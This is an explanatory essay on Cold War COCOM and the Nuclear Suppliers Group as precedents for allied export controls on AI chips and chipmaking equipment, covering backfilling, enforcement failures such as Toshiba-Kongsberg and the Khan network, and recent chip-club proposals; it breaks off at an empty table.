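# COCOM and the Nuclear Suppliers Group as models for allied AI chip controls

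## AI chips and the first supplier club: COCOM, 1949–1994

A supplier club, which some scholars call a supplier cartel, is a group of states that produce a technology and coordinate limits on its export. The Western allies ran one against the communist bloc from 1949 to 1994, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). Exporters of nuclear technology have run another, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, since 1975. Since 2022, several writers and lawmakers have proposed a similar club to limit exports, mainly to China, of the chips used to train and run AI and the machines that make them.

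The case for such a club begins with the fact that making an AI chip takes several countries. American firms, Nvidia above all, design most of the leading chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, building the circuits on silicon wafers. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes mostly from South Korea. Chipmaking equipment comes chiefly from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. It includes tools that lay down thin films of material, tools that etch patterns into the films, and lithography machines, which print the patterns with light. The Dutch firm ASML and Japanese firms both sell deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, the older kind. Only ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use a much shorter wavelength and print finer features in a single exposure. A chipmaker without EUV can approach those features by exposing the same layer several times on a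 DUV machine, but this takes longer and spoils more chips.

An American export ban therefore reaches only part of the supply chain. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States cannot substantially slow China's progress unless the allies that make memory chips and chipmaking equipment cooperate. If Washington bans the sale of an American etching tool and a Japanese firm offers a comparable one, the Chinese buyer orders from the Japanese firm. Making the sales that another supplier has given up is usually called backfilling.

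### The logic of a supplier club

In a hypothetical market, firms in countries A, B and C each sell the same etching tool, and a Chinese chipmaker buys ten a year from each firm at $5 million apiece. If country A bans its firm from selling to China, the chipmaker can still get its 30 tools by buying 15 from each of the other two firms. A's firm loses $50 million a year in sales, and its two rivals gain $25 million each, some of which they can spend on designing a better tool. If B then joins the ban, C's firm gets the whole $150 million order, provided it can build the tools fast enough. The reward for staying out therefore grows as more countries join, and the chipmaker is cut off only when C joins too.

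If A's firm had been the world's only maker, A's refusal alone would have kept the tool from the buyer, at least until the buyer learned to build it. EUV lithography is close to that case. Much other chipmaking equipment looks more like the case with three firms.

The Japanese firm Komatsu backfilled Soviet orders for heavy machinery while its American competitor, Caterpillar, waited for American export licences. Caterpillar's share of the Soviet market fell from 85 per cent in 1978 to about 15 per cent in 1984, according to the Multinational Monitor (1987). Sanctions also cost Caterpillar an order for 200 pipelaying machines worth about $100 million, and the business did not return when Washington lifted them.

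A club therefore needs members that together control nearly all of the supply. They must broadly agree about the threat, because each gives up sales for a security benefit that all of them share. They need a way to detect cheating, since once all three countries refuse, any one of them can quietly take the $150 million order. They also need a reward for staying in or a penalty for selling, large enough to weigh against the lost business. The U.S. Congress has used the same reasoning. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* reports that Congress wants allied coordination so that buyers find no alternative source and American exporters do not lose out to competitors who face looser controls.

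### How COCOM worked

COCOM grew out of secret talks among the United States, Britain and France, and began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research arm of Congress, doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that the founders had ever written down their understanding. There was no treaty, and members had no legal duty to attend meetings or follow decisions. By the end, the 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO state except Iceland. The headquarters was an annex of the American embassy, where delegates met in an awkward L-shaped room in the basement, according to Lipson's *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (1999). Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989) puts the permanent staff at about a dozen and the annual budget at roughly $500,000.

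COCOM was deliberately informal. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that a formal COCOM would probably collapse, because parliaments would have to debate the embargo openly and some members, notably France, would not acknowledge it publicly.

Members agreed on three control lists of items that firms could export only with a government licence. One covered munitions and another atomic energy. Most disputes concerned the third, the industrial list. It covered dual-use goods, meaning goods, software or know-how with both civilian and military uses, such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. This list had three grades. Members agreed not to sell List I items to the bloc without special permission. They could sell List II items up to a fixed quantity, and List III items freely if they monitored the end use and reported the sale. By one estimate,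 the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then fell to 170 in August 1954 and stood at 149 in 1976.

Every COCOM decision needed unanimity. This rule makes sense for adding an item, since a member that objects is unlikely to enforce the control, but it works less well for removing one. A National Academies panel pointed out in *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987) that a single objection could keep an item on the list after most members had stopped believing in the control, and that those members might then enforce it laxly.

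Member governments did all the enforcement, licensing their own exporters and prosecuting their own offenders. For trade within the West, a government could ask the buyer's government for an import certificate, usually a pledge that the goods would not be re-exported to a forbidden country. The 1987 panel found that practice varied considerably among members, and it called the monitoring of exports to third countries the weakest part of the system.

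### Who asked for exceptions

A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item to the bloc applied to its own government. If the government backed the sale, it took the request to Paris, where delegates considered such cases every week. One objection could block a request, but members blocked very few, according to figures collected by the Office of Technology Assessment.

| Year | Requests | Requests from the US | Approved | Refused | US requests refused |
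|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 1,243 | 12 | 0 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 1,646 | 22 | 0 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 884 | 36 | 0 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 836 | 31 | 0 |

The remaining requests were pending or withdrawn. The United States, by reputation the strictest member, was also the largest applicant. It made around two-fifths of the requests in these years and, in most years, received nearly half of the approvals. None of its own requests was refused. It objected in 30 of the 31 cases that failed in 1977.

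The allies concluded that Washington was using COCOM's exceptions process for commercial advantage. French officials complained of hypocrisy and of members who blocked a rival's sale until they had the same product to offer. A more innocent explanation is that American firms led the world in computers, which made up more than half the value of approved exceptions from 1974 to 1977. The National Academies panel looked for evidence that Washington had used the process for commercial advantage and found none.

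The low refusal rate probably makes COCOM look more permissive than it was. Firms had little reason to file requests they expected to fail, and governments often settled awkward cases privately, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China. Delay could also have the same effect as a refusal if the buyer gave up waiting. The rules called for an answer within 18 days, with extensions, but American agencies often missed the deadline.

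A member could also declare a "national interest exception" and go ahead despite the committee's decision, but this happened only about a dozen times in 30 years. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions for embargoed goods bound for the Soviet Union.

The United States kept a longer control list than COCOM's throughout, so companies in other member countries could take sales that American companies were denied. In July 1978 President Carter refused Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. He reversed the decision the following April, but the contract eventually went to a French company.

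### American aid and the Battle Act

American aid held this loose body together in its early years. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. In October 1951 the U.S. Congress tried to use that dependence to enforce the embargo by passing the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, usually called the Battle Act. A country that knowingly allowed embargoed goods to reach the Soviet bloc would lose all American military, economic and financial aid. The president could waive the penalty if ending aid would clearly harm American security, but not if the shipment contained arms or atomic energy materials.

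No president ever cut off aid under the act. One reason, the Office of Technology Assessment found, was that Washington agreed to exceptions in COCOM, partly because an approved exception gave the president grounds for a waiver. The threat may also have worked. But ending all aid to a NATO ally over a shipment of machinery was probably too drastic, and the allies could see that. U.S. leverage also shrank as aid fell to about $2 billion by 1955 and the trade it was meant to restrain grew to nearly $2.5 billion.

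### The China differential

The allies' first serious break with Washington was over China. During the Korean War, COCOM members set up a separate China Committee (CHINCOM) with stricter rules than those for the Soviet Union. The gap between the two sets of rules became known as the China differential. In February 1954 the British trade minister told Parliament that Britain barred the export of about 480 items or categories of industrial equipment to China and about 250 to the Soviet Union (Hansard 1954). A list review later that year widened the gap by cutting controls on exports to the Soviet Union.

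Many allies saw no sense in denying China what the Soviet Union could buy, so they began to use the exceptions procedure to get around the China controls. The value of exceptions for China rose from $3 million in 1954 to $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956, according to Kalijarvi's 1957 *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*. When Harold Macmillan proposed that Britain remove items from the China list on its own, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned him of "a collapse of the entire cooperative structure" (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the United Kingdom*).

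The last round of talks took three weeks. On 7 May 1957 France proposed to phase out the differential within a year, and the United States proposed a shorter list with tighter controls on what remained. Neither plan won unanimous support. On 23 May the United States accepted a compromise that most members found acceptable, but Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it, according to the CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957). A week later the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told the Commons that Britain would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc, and predicted that most of the other members would follow (Hansard, 1957). The differential was over, and at a news conference on 5 June President Eisenhower conceded that he saw little advantage in keeping it, according to an editor's note to *Letter From Prime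 Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower* (Macmillan, 1957).

COCOM survived, but the episode shows that the unanimity rule did little to protect the strictest member. The United States could formally veto any relaxation, but because COCOM had no treaty, a government that lost patience could announce its own list. The stakes were also modest. The CIA estimated that ending the differential would let China import between $35 million and $190 million more a year, when its trade with the non-communist world was worth nearly $1 billion. The top of that range assumed that Washington relaxed its own embargo as well.

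### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known violation began in April 1981, when Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four computer-controlled milling machines for $17.4 million. Each machine stood two storeys high and could move its cutting tools along nine axes at once, which allowed it to shape very smooth ship propellers up to 30 feet across. Smoother propellers make submarines quieter and harder to track. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the controllers and software. A second deal in April 1983, worth $10.7 million, was for four five-axis machines.

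COCOM's rules forbade the sale of machines with more than two axes. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (King's College London, 2014) reports that the companies got their licences by telling the Japanese and Norwegian ministries that the equipment was a simpler, permitted model for civilian use. All eight machines went to Leningrad. Accounts differ on how the sale was discovered. In one, an employee of a Japanese trading company reported it to COCOM after trying to blackmail his colleagues. In the other, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. Routine inspection did not catch the sale in either account, although the machines weighed about 220 tonnes each.

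The scandal broke in 1987. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, a loss of perhaps $100 million or more, and Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine only 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended sentences (*Los Angeles Times*, *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*). The convictions covered only parts and software, because the three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had run out. Congress went further in 1988, banning imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg for three years and barring both firms and the Toshiba parent company from American government contracts for the same period, according to *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (Marks 2023).

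How much harm the sale did is unclear. King's College London reports estimates of the damage to the U.S. Navy ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion. In a September 1987 statement, the Reagan administration called the diversion a graphic example of damage to collective security (Reagan Library, 1987). Yet American officials later contradicted one another about whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the machines arrived. Toshiba maintained that the Soviets already had French equipment (*Los Angeles Times*, *Toshiba: Soviets Already Had Technology*). Norwegian police concluded that a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union 140 computerised milling devices between 1974 and 1984 (*Los Angeles Times*, *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*). If the police were right, the Toshiba sale was one of several sources of help, and COCOM had missed the others for a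 decade.

### Did COCOM slow Soviet computing?

The Soviet Union ended the Cold War far behind the West in computing, but it is harder to say how much of that gap was due to COCOM. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, conclude that for practical purposes the controls worked, though much of their evidence concerns leaks. Smugglers moved semiconductor equipment in the late 1970s and an advanced American VAX computer in 1983. Wrubel, drawing on American press and intelligence reports, writes that the main Soviet mainframe series copied IBM's and that the Agat personal computer copied the Apple II. This counts somewhat in COCOM's favour, because a country that relies on copying stays behind the countries it copies.

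COCOM also allowed many exports, including computer sales worth $168 million in 1977 alone. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that a French sale of semiconductor technology to Poland had probably already helped Soviet chipmaking. American rules would have blocked that sale. In the first half of the 1980s, members tightened the controls by adding certain types of semiconductor manufacturing equipment to the list and settling a ten-year argument over which computers to deny the Soviet military.

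The largest difficulty in judging COCOM's effect is the Soviet economy. Galeev and Sastry describe Soviet archives in which a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Olympic Committee all competed for the same IBM computer, often outbidding one another. Machines that got through the embargo went to whoever won that competition, with little regard for where they would be most useful. Marks, who thinks export controls played a critical part in the Cold War, concedes that their success was partly due to Soviet and Chinese isolation. Stalin kept his bloc out of the Marshall Plan, and neither country sought open trade with the West, so there was much less commerce to police.

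COCOM's effect is hard to separate from that of the planned economy, because both operated over the same decades and there is no Cold War without COCOM to compare against. The most defensible reading is that the controls made particular machines more expensive and slower to obtain, while Soviet institutions wasted much of what arrived. This doesn't show that COCOM caused the gap, but it is consistent with the judgement of the 1987 National Academies panel, which called COCOM "a reasonably effective, albeit imperfect, instrument".

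### Why the members dissolved it

By 1990 two of the conditions that had sustained COCOM were failing. The shared threat was disappearing with the communist governments of Eastern Europe, and in June 1990 members dropped 30 entries from the industrial list. Supply was also spreading beyond the membership. *Finding Common Ground* (1991), by a National Academies panel, found that newly industrialising countries in Asia, with the notable exception of Hong Kong, had taken few concrete steps to control exports. Taiwan had no formal control system, yet in 1989 the United States approved licences for about $12 billion of exports to it. The panel called the American threat to cut off uncooperative countries hollow, since those countries could buy elsewhere and American firms needed the sales.

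Accounts differ on who moved first to close COCOM. American officials traced the decision to a meeting between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin in April 1993, while one journalist credited German demands. According to Lipson, governments worried about their firms' competitiveness, and many thought the United States dominated the committee. Perhaps most important, the US government had come to believe that the embargo was holding back market reform in Russia and China and the conversion of Russian arms factories to civilian work.

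On 16 November 1993 the members agreed to dissolve COCOM, and it ended on 31 March 1994. They had hoped to have a successor ready by then, but talks stalled over Russian arms sales to Iran. For more than two years each government applied the old controls at its own discretion, until 33 states, including Russia, founded the looser Wassenaar Arrangement in July 1996.

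## The Nuclear Suppliers Group since the 1975 London meetings

On 18 May 1974 India carried out what it described as a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied under a mid-1950s deal and that used American heavy water. The deal predated the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the reactor had no safeguards, which are the inspections and accounting the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays out of weapons.

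A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that fissions most easily. Both processes have civilian uses, so governments could sell reprocessing and enrichment plants in good faith.

Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, bars members from exporting nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply. Fifteen states met informally in Vienna from 1971 to 1974 to work out which items this covered, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). They became known as the Zangger Committee, after their Swiss chairman. But their list was short, and France, a large exporter, would not accept a list tied to a treaty it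 had refused to sign. India had not signed the treaty either.

US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and his planning staff came up with the idea of a new group that July. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, reconstructs what followed from British and American archives. Washington invited Britain, France, West Germany, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union. The seven met secretly in London from 1975, so the group was at first often called the London Club. The Soviet Union was COCOM's main target, but it joined this group as a supplier because Moscow, like Washington, did not want new nuclear powers.

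### What the seven agreed and what France refused

The seven quickly agreed on a trigger list, so called because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. By November 1975 they had also agreed on guidelines, under which a buyer had to promise not to use the goods for any nuclear explosion, to guard them physically, and to obtain similar assurances before passing them on. A buyer of an enrichment plant could not enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent. Suppliers also promised "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, but each was free to decide what that meant.

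The seven suppliers could not agree on how far safeguards should reach. If safeguards cover only the imported item, a country can build an uninspected reactor next to the inspected one it bought. Full-scope safeguards close that gap by covering every nuclear facility in the country. Before the September 1975 meeting, British officials counted four of the seven in favour of full-scope safeguards and two more that would accept them if France did. France refused because it regarded the NPT as discriminatory and did not want its export policy tied to the treaty. French officials also told the British that they wanted to avoid a COCOM for nuclear technology. They wanted common rules mainly so that no supplier could win a contract by asking for weaker safeguards.

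The British tried to get around this with an approach they called "contamination", under which any facility that safeguarded material passed through would itself come under safeguards. American officials doubted that the French would like this much better.

By 1977 the group had grown to 15 members. It had considered inviting Australia but decided against it, because it would then have had to invite other uranium sellers too, namely South Africa, Niger and Gabon. In February 1978 the IAEA published the group's guidelines, partly because press leaks had already made the group look like a secret cartel. By then the members had stopped meeting, and the full group did not meet again for more than 13 years. France feared that developing countries would see another session as the suppliers acting together against them. The Carter administration cared most about reprocessing and had moved that argument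 to a separate international study.

### The parts that Khan bought

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, the enrichment company set up under a 1970 treaty between Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. He gave Pakistan Urenco's designs for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to separate the lighter isotope from the heavier. In 1975 he went home to run Pakistan's enrichment programme.

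The trigger list would have covered the sale of a finished enrichment plant, but Pakistan could buy components instead. Khan bought them from Urenco's own suppliers in Europe. The components also had ordinary industrial uses, and the London negotiators had discussed such "grey area" goods without agreeing any controls on them. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

In 1976 the British government learned that Pakistan might be looking for inverters, which control the electricity supply to motors. Lifts use them, and a high-frequency type can drive centrifuges. A British trade official worried that licensing inverters would hurt ordinary exports, but in October 1978 he accepted that it was the only practicable way to stop the sale. Britain then asked other governments to license them too, first the five whose firms it believed made inverters (the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands,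 France and Switzerland) and then six whose firms might.

Stewart thinks the suppliers group would probably have become the main forum for controlling such goods if it had kept meeting. His own evidence gives some reason for doubt. Britain avoided the group partly because France preferred informal contacts and partly because the Soviet Union belonged to it, a problem that more meetings would not have removed. London was trying to keep Pakistan from drifting towards Moscow and feared that the Soviets would exploit the affair.

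### Iraq and the rules of 1992

Members met again in The Hague in March 1991. Stewart finds that they did so mainly because of Iraq's secret weapons programme, which had relied on large illicit purchases much as Pakistan's had. But Carlton Thorne, the American official who chaired the working group on dual-use goods, later said governments had known about the problem for years. In his view, the Gulf War mostly created the support they needed to agree quickly.

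The working group met four times in nine months. In April 1992 in Warsaw, members adopted a second control list, covering dual-use goods. They also made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons, with exceptions for safety and for existing contracts.

Iraq does less to explain the second decision. It was a party to the NPT and had already accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, so the new condition would not have stopped it. The condition was a response to India's nuclear test 18 years earlier, and it passed because France had changed its position. France told its partners in March 1991 that it was ready to do so, and joined the NPT in August 1992. By then, the United States, West Germany and others had adopted the condition on their own.

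### How the group works

The group still has no treaty. The *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026), delivered for the Argentine chair, describes the guidelines as voluntary and says that governments carry them out through their own laws and licensing. Part 1 covers nuclear material, equipment and technology. Part 2 covers dual-use goods and, according to slides from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), includes "catch-all" controls, which let a government require a licence for an unlisted item if it suspects a weapons use. Members wanted these controls to prevent purchases like Khan's.

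Each member government applies the group's guidelines to its own exporters, and the group does not vote on ordinary sales the way COCOM voted on exceptions. A government that refuses a licence for a dual-use item tells the other members, who are expected to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. This is the group's main protection against backfilling, where one supplier makes a sale that another has refused. Changes to the rules, new members and exemptions all need consensus.

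The group still applies special rules to enrichment and reprocessing exports. The 2011 guidelines, which the Istanbul think tank EDAM (2012) reproduces, replaced a general call for "restraint" with a list of conditions. Among other things, the buyer must comply with its safeguards obligations, run effective export controls and accept safeguards in perpetuity. A review that ended in 2024 left the arrangements for enrichment technology unchanged.

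No one can punish a member that ignores the group's guidelines. As early as 1994, members worried that Russia was breaking the new full-scope condition by agreeing to supply India with a power plant and enriched uranium, but they could do little except complain.

### India, Pakistan and China

The largest exception to the 1992 rule went to India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. In 2005 the United States and India agreed to open civilian nuclear trade. India would put its civilian reactors under IAEA safeguards, keep its military ones outside them, and maintain its moratorium on testing. American law and the group's guidelines both barred the trade, so the United States changed its law and then lobbied the other suppliers. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that resisted, but on 6 September 2008 the group exempted India by consensus.

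By the time China joined the group in 2004, it had built one reactor at Chashma in Pakistan and agreed to supply a second. Pakistan, like India, has never signed the NPT and does not accept full-scope safeguards. China nonetheless supplied two more reactors at Chashma, arguing that an agreement from before it joined covered them, and later two larger ones near Karachi. The United States disputed the argument, but the sales went ahead. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the country's nuclear export controls as stringent in *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010), published while the third and fourth Chashma reactors were in dispute. IAEA inspectors visit the Chinese-supplied reactors but not Pakistan's weapons facilities.

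India and Pakistan both applied for full membership in 2016. Most members supported India. China led the objections, arguing that new members must belong to the NPT, and the consensus rule allowed it to block India's bid. The bid was still stalled in June 2026, when Slovakia reaffirmed its support during a visit by India's prime minister, as the India Gazette reported in *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

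India can manage without membership because the 2008 exemption already lets it buy from members. Australia, a member of the group, agreed to sell it uranium in July 2026 (Dutta, 2026, *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*). But as a non-member, India has no say in the group's rules and no veto over Pakistan's entry.

The technical work has continued regardless. The group had 48 participating governments in 2026, and in April of that year the IAEA published the group's latest revised control lists. The 2025 changes included a new temperature range for controlled turboexpanders, machines that cool gas by letting it expand. Control lists need such detailed updates because without them they soon cover the wrong goods.

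### Gheorghe's theory of the nuclear market

Ten states have built nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people expected in 1974. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Gheorghe gives much of the credit to the suppliers group, which she calls a cartel. She argues that competition among sellers helps a buyer who wants a bomb. A seller that fears losing the contract will cut the price, offer a better plant or ask fewer questions about its use. The buyer's options also grow quickly with the number of suppliers. A buyer who has ten possible suppliers and asks four at a time to bid can choose among 210 groups of four.

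India is her main example. Homi Bhabha, who ran its atomic programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow in July 1955, while the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. He kept the Americans unsure of what the Soviets had offered, and let Britain know that France was interested. Britain then supplied the design for India's first research reactor on better terms than the French had proposed. India refused IAEA safeguards on what it imported. American firms helped with its first reprocessing plant, which was producing plutonium by 1964.

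A cartel stops this game by making every seller insist on the same terms. Sellers have little reason to form one, so in Gheorghe's account the great powers have to organise it. Their success depends on how many of them there are and how intense their rivalry is. A single dominant power can impose rules most easily, two can manage it if relations are tolerable, and several in intense competition will do worst.

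She tests this by dividing the nuclear age into periods and tracing who supplied 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors, and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants worldwide.

| Period | Great-power relations | Prediction | New nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two superpowers, intense rivalry | Steep growth | 7 |
| 1975–90 | Two superpowers, milder rivalry | Slowdown | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | One dominant power | Plateau | 1, offset by South Africa's disarmament |

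Her other two cases, South Korea and Romania, both tried to acquire the means to make a bomb, but neither built one. By her count, 12 states in the late 1970s wanted nuclear weapons or the ability to build them at short notice. By 2014, only Saudi Arabia was still seeking either.

The pattern fits Gheorghe's theory, but other theories predict it too. Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, offers two. One is that the body of treaties and norms against nuclear weapons grew stronger over these decades, whatever the balance of power. The other is that suppliers sold freely in the 1950s because they did not understand the risk, learned of it from India's nuclear test, and would be unlikely to sell so freely again even if the great powers fell out. Early thinks the real test will be Gheorghe's prediction that proliferation will rise as the world becomes multipolar. In 2020, he expected this to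 take another 10 to 20 years to judge.

Gheorghe describes the group as highly effective in her second period, but according to Stewart's history, the full membership did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991. The published guidelines may have been enough to restrain the sale of complete plants. The United States also put direct pressure on sellers, and France gave up its contract for a reprocessing plant in Pakistan. But Gheorghe's figures leave out trade in component parts, which is how Pakistan got its centrifuges. Her data support the claim that the open market in complete enrichment and reprocessing plants shrank after 1975, but they are much weaker evidence of what a determined buyer could do without that market.

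### Kemp's centrifuges and the case for delay

Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and a former science adviser at the State Department, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly any state can now build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or controlled imports. He studied the history of some 20 national programmes and the technical demands of the centrifuge, and drew on formerly secret American and British government studies. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*.

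Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he examined 21 programmes and found 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Jenkins gives a slightly different count of 13 out of 20 states, also a majority.

Enriching uranium for a bomb now takes a much smaller plant than it did during the Second World War. The wartime American plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people and covered 44 acres. According to a passage from Kemp quoted in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), a centrifuge plant able to make enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria, run off one diesel generator, and cost perhaps $20 million in 2014. A plant that small is also hard to find. Braun and Chyba also describe rings in which proliferating countries outside the group trade the technology among themselves.

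If, as Kemp found, many states could have built a bomb and few did, a shortage of equipment cannot fully explain the outcomes in Gheorghe's table. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges but did not go on to build weapons. Kemp attributes this restraint to security, alliances and norms, and would prefer that governments address the reasons states want weapons.

Supporters of export controls usually reply that even leaky controls can be worth having because they delay the buyer. Koch, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, makes delay a central theme of *Frustration and Delay* (2019), which examines the secondary effects of supply-side controls. A programme that must make its own parts, or buy them through front companies, will usually take longer and fail more often. In the meantime, a government may fall, a threat may recede, or an intelligence service may discover the programme.

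Kemp concedes that the institutions of some countries, such as Libya and possibly Iraq, held them back, and that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse. The disagreement is therefore partly about which countries matter. Controls probably hinder a badly organised programme more than they hinder a committed state with competent engineers.

### Selling on conditions and denying a rival

The United States, Russia and China all belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group because each would be worse off if more countries had nuclear weapons. The group exists partly to promote trade, and a buyer that accepts its conditions can normally get a reactor regardless of political alignment. COCOM's purpose was to keep a rival bloc behind, so the Soviet Union could not have become an ordinary customer by promising peaceful use. It could not have been a useful member either, because its delegate would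 have vetoed the control list.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation observes that modern export control regimes have avoided singling out particular states and have admitted some with poor export records, hoping that they would improve. It argues that this helped Russia gain more access to Western technology, which it used for its military. The center suggests that it may be time to bring back elements of COCOM against Russia and China.

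In October 2018, the United States adopted a presumption of denial for many nuclear transfers to China, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). American officials feared that China would use civilian reactor technology in naval propulsion, and that floating power plants would help its military in the East and South China Seas. The United States acted through its own licensing rules because China was a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and adding such a policy to the group's guidelines would have required China's consent.

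AI chip controls meant to hold China back have the same purpose as COCOM's embargo, and a group enforcing them would have to exclude China. It could still copy the Nuclear Suppliers Group's methods, such as regular list reviews and shared notices of refused licences. But it could not count on a shared fear like the one about nuclear proliferation that led the Soviet Union to join the London meetings in 1975.

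## Proposals for a chip club and the Dutch and Japanese controls, 2022–2024

When chips became a concern, the allies already had a forum for controlling dual-use goods in the Wassenaar Arrangement, COCOM's successor. Its 42 members include the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Russia, but not China or Taiwan.

Under its founding text (1996), the Wassenaar Arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Each member decides for itself whether to license a sale. If one member refuses a sale, another can still approve it but must tell the group within 60 days, by which time the goods may have shipped. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, expects a member to consult the one that refused before approving the sale.

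All Wassenaar decisions need consensus. Since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used its veto to block updates to the control list, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *EU updates dual-use control list*. William Reinsch, a former American export control official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out in *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!* (CSIS, 2023) that the arrangement has no way to expel a member. He expects that if the others tried to expel one, they would lose three or four. He also thinks a group that makes decisions at one meeting a year is too slow for this technology.

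Despite the deadlock, members agreed in December 2025 on changes to the entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The vetoes have mattered most for emerging technologies. Several European governments responded with national control lists, and in May 2024 EU ministers promised to work on adding to EU law the controls that Russia had blocked, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). The EU's 2025 list includes some of them. But even if Russia had not been a member, Wassenaar would have had to break its founding promise to adopt a control aimed at China.

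### Wolf and Weinstein's proposal

In May 2022 Kevin Wolf, who had run export controls at the US Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, and Emily Weinstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, proposed a new group of what they called techno-democracies. They thought the war in Ukraine had created an opportunity for one. For years, allied governments had told Washington that their laws let them control little beyond the items on the existing regimes' lists, but after the invasion they changed their laws and restricted ordinary commercial goods bound for Russia and Belarus.

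The new group would adopt traditional controls that Russia was blocking in the existing regimes and address issues outside those regimes' mandates. These issues included China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies, the security of allied supply chains, the use of commercial technology in human rights abuses, and Chinese and Russian policies of using civilian technology for military purposes. Wolf and Weinstein wanted to keep the existing regimes. They ruled out using the new one for trade protection, though they admitted that the line would be hard to draw.

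They left open which countries should join first, but insisted on including both European and Pacific allies. The members would begin by writing down what they had already agreed to do about Russia, and then adopt a charter. Their first new control would probably cover unlisted goods sold to military users in countries under arms embargoes. Several governments already had such rules and would only need to align them.

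Members would need to change their national laws so that they could control items that no existing regime listed and restrict sales to particular countries, buyers and uses. They would also have to hire more technical staff and coordinate licensing and enforcement with one another.

In return, members would trade more freely with one another, and most American extraterritorial controls would not apply to exports from their territory. The United States had already made this offer to countries that matched its controls on Russia. The offer was easier to use than the Battle Act's threat to end all aid, because Washington could grant or withhold it country by country without rupturing an alliance. But the proposal contained no voting rule, and it acknowledged that few issues would unite the allies as clearly as Russia's invasion of Ukraine had.

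### Other designs

Later proposals were narrower. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* (2022), by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Hideki Tomoshige, focused on China's advanced chip industry and proposed including Singapore, Israel and Taiwan, which have large chip sectors but are outside Wassenaar. Bhandari's *COCOM 2.0* (2024) proposed a forum where allies could discuss American rules before Washington issued them. Writing in the defence publication C4ISRNET in 2024, the technology lawyer André Brunel called for a binding treaty.

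| Proposal | Members | Scope | Voting | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
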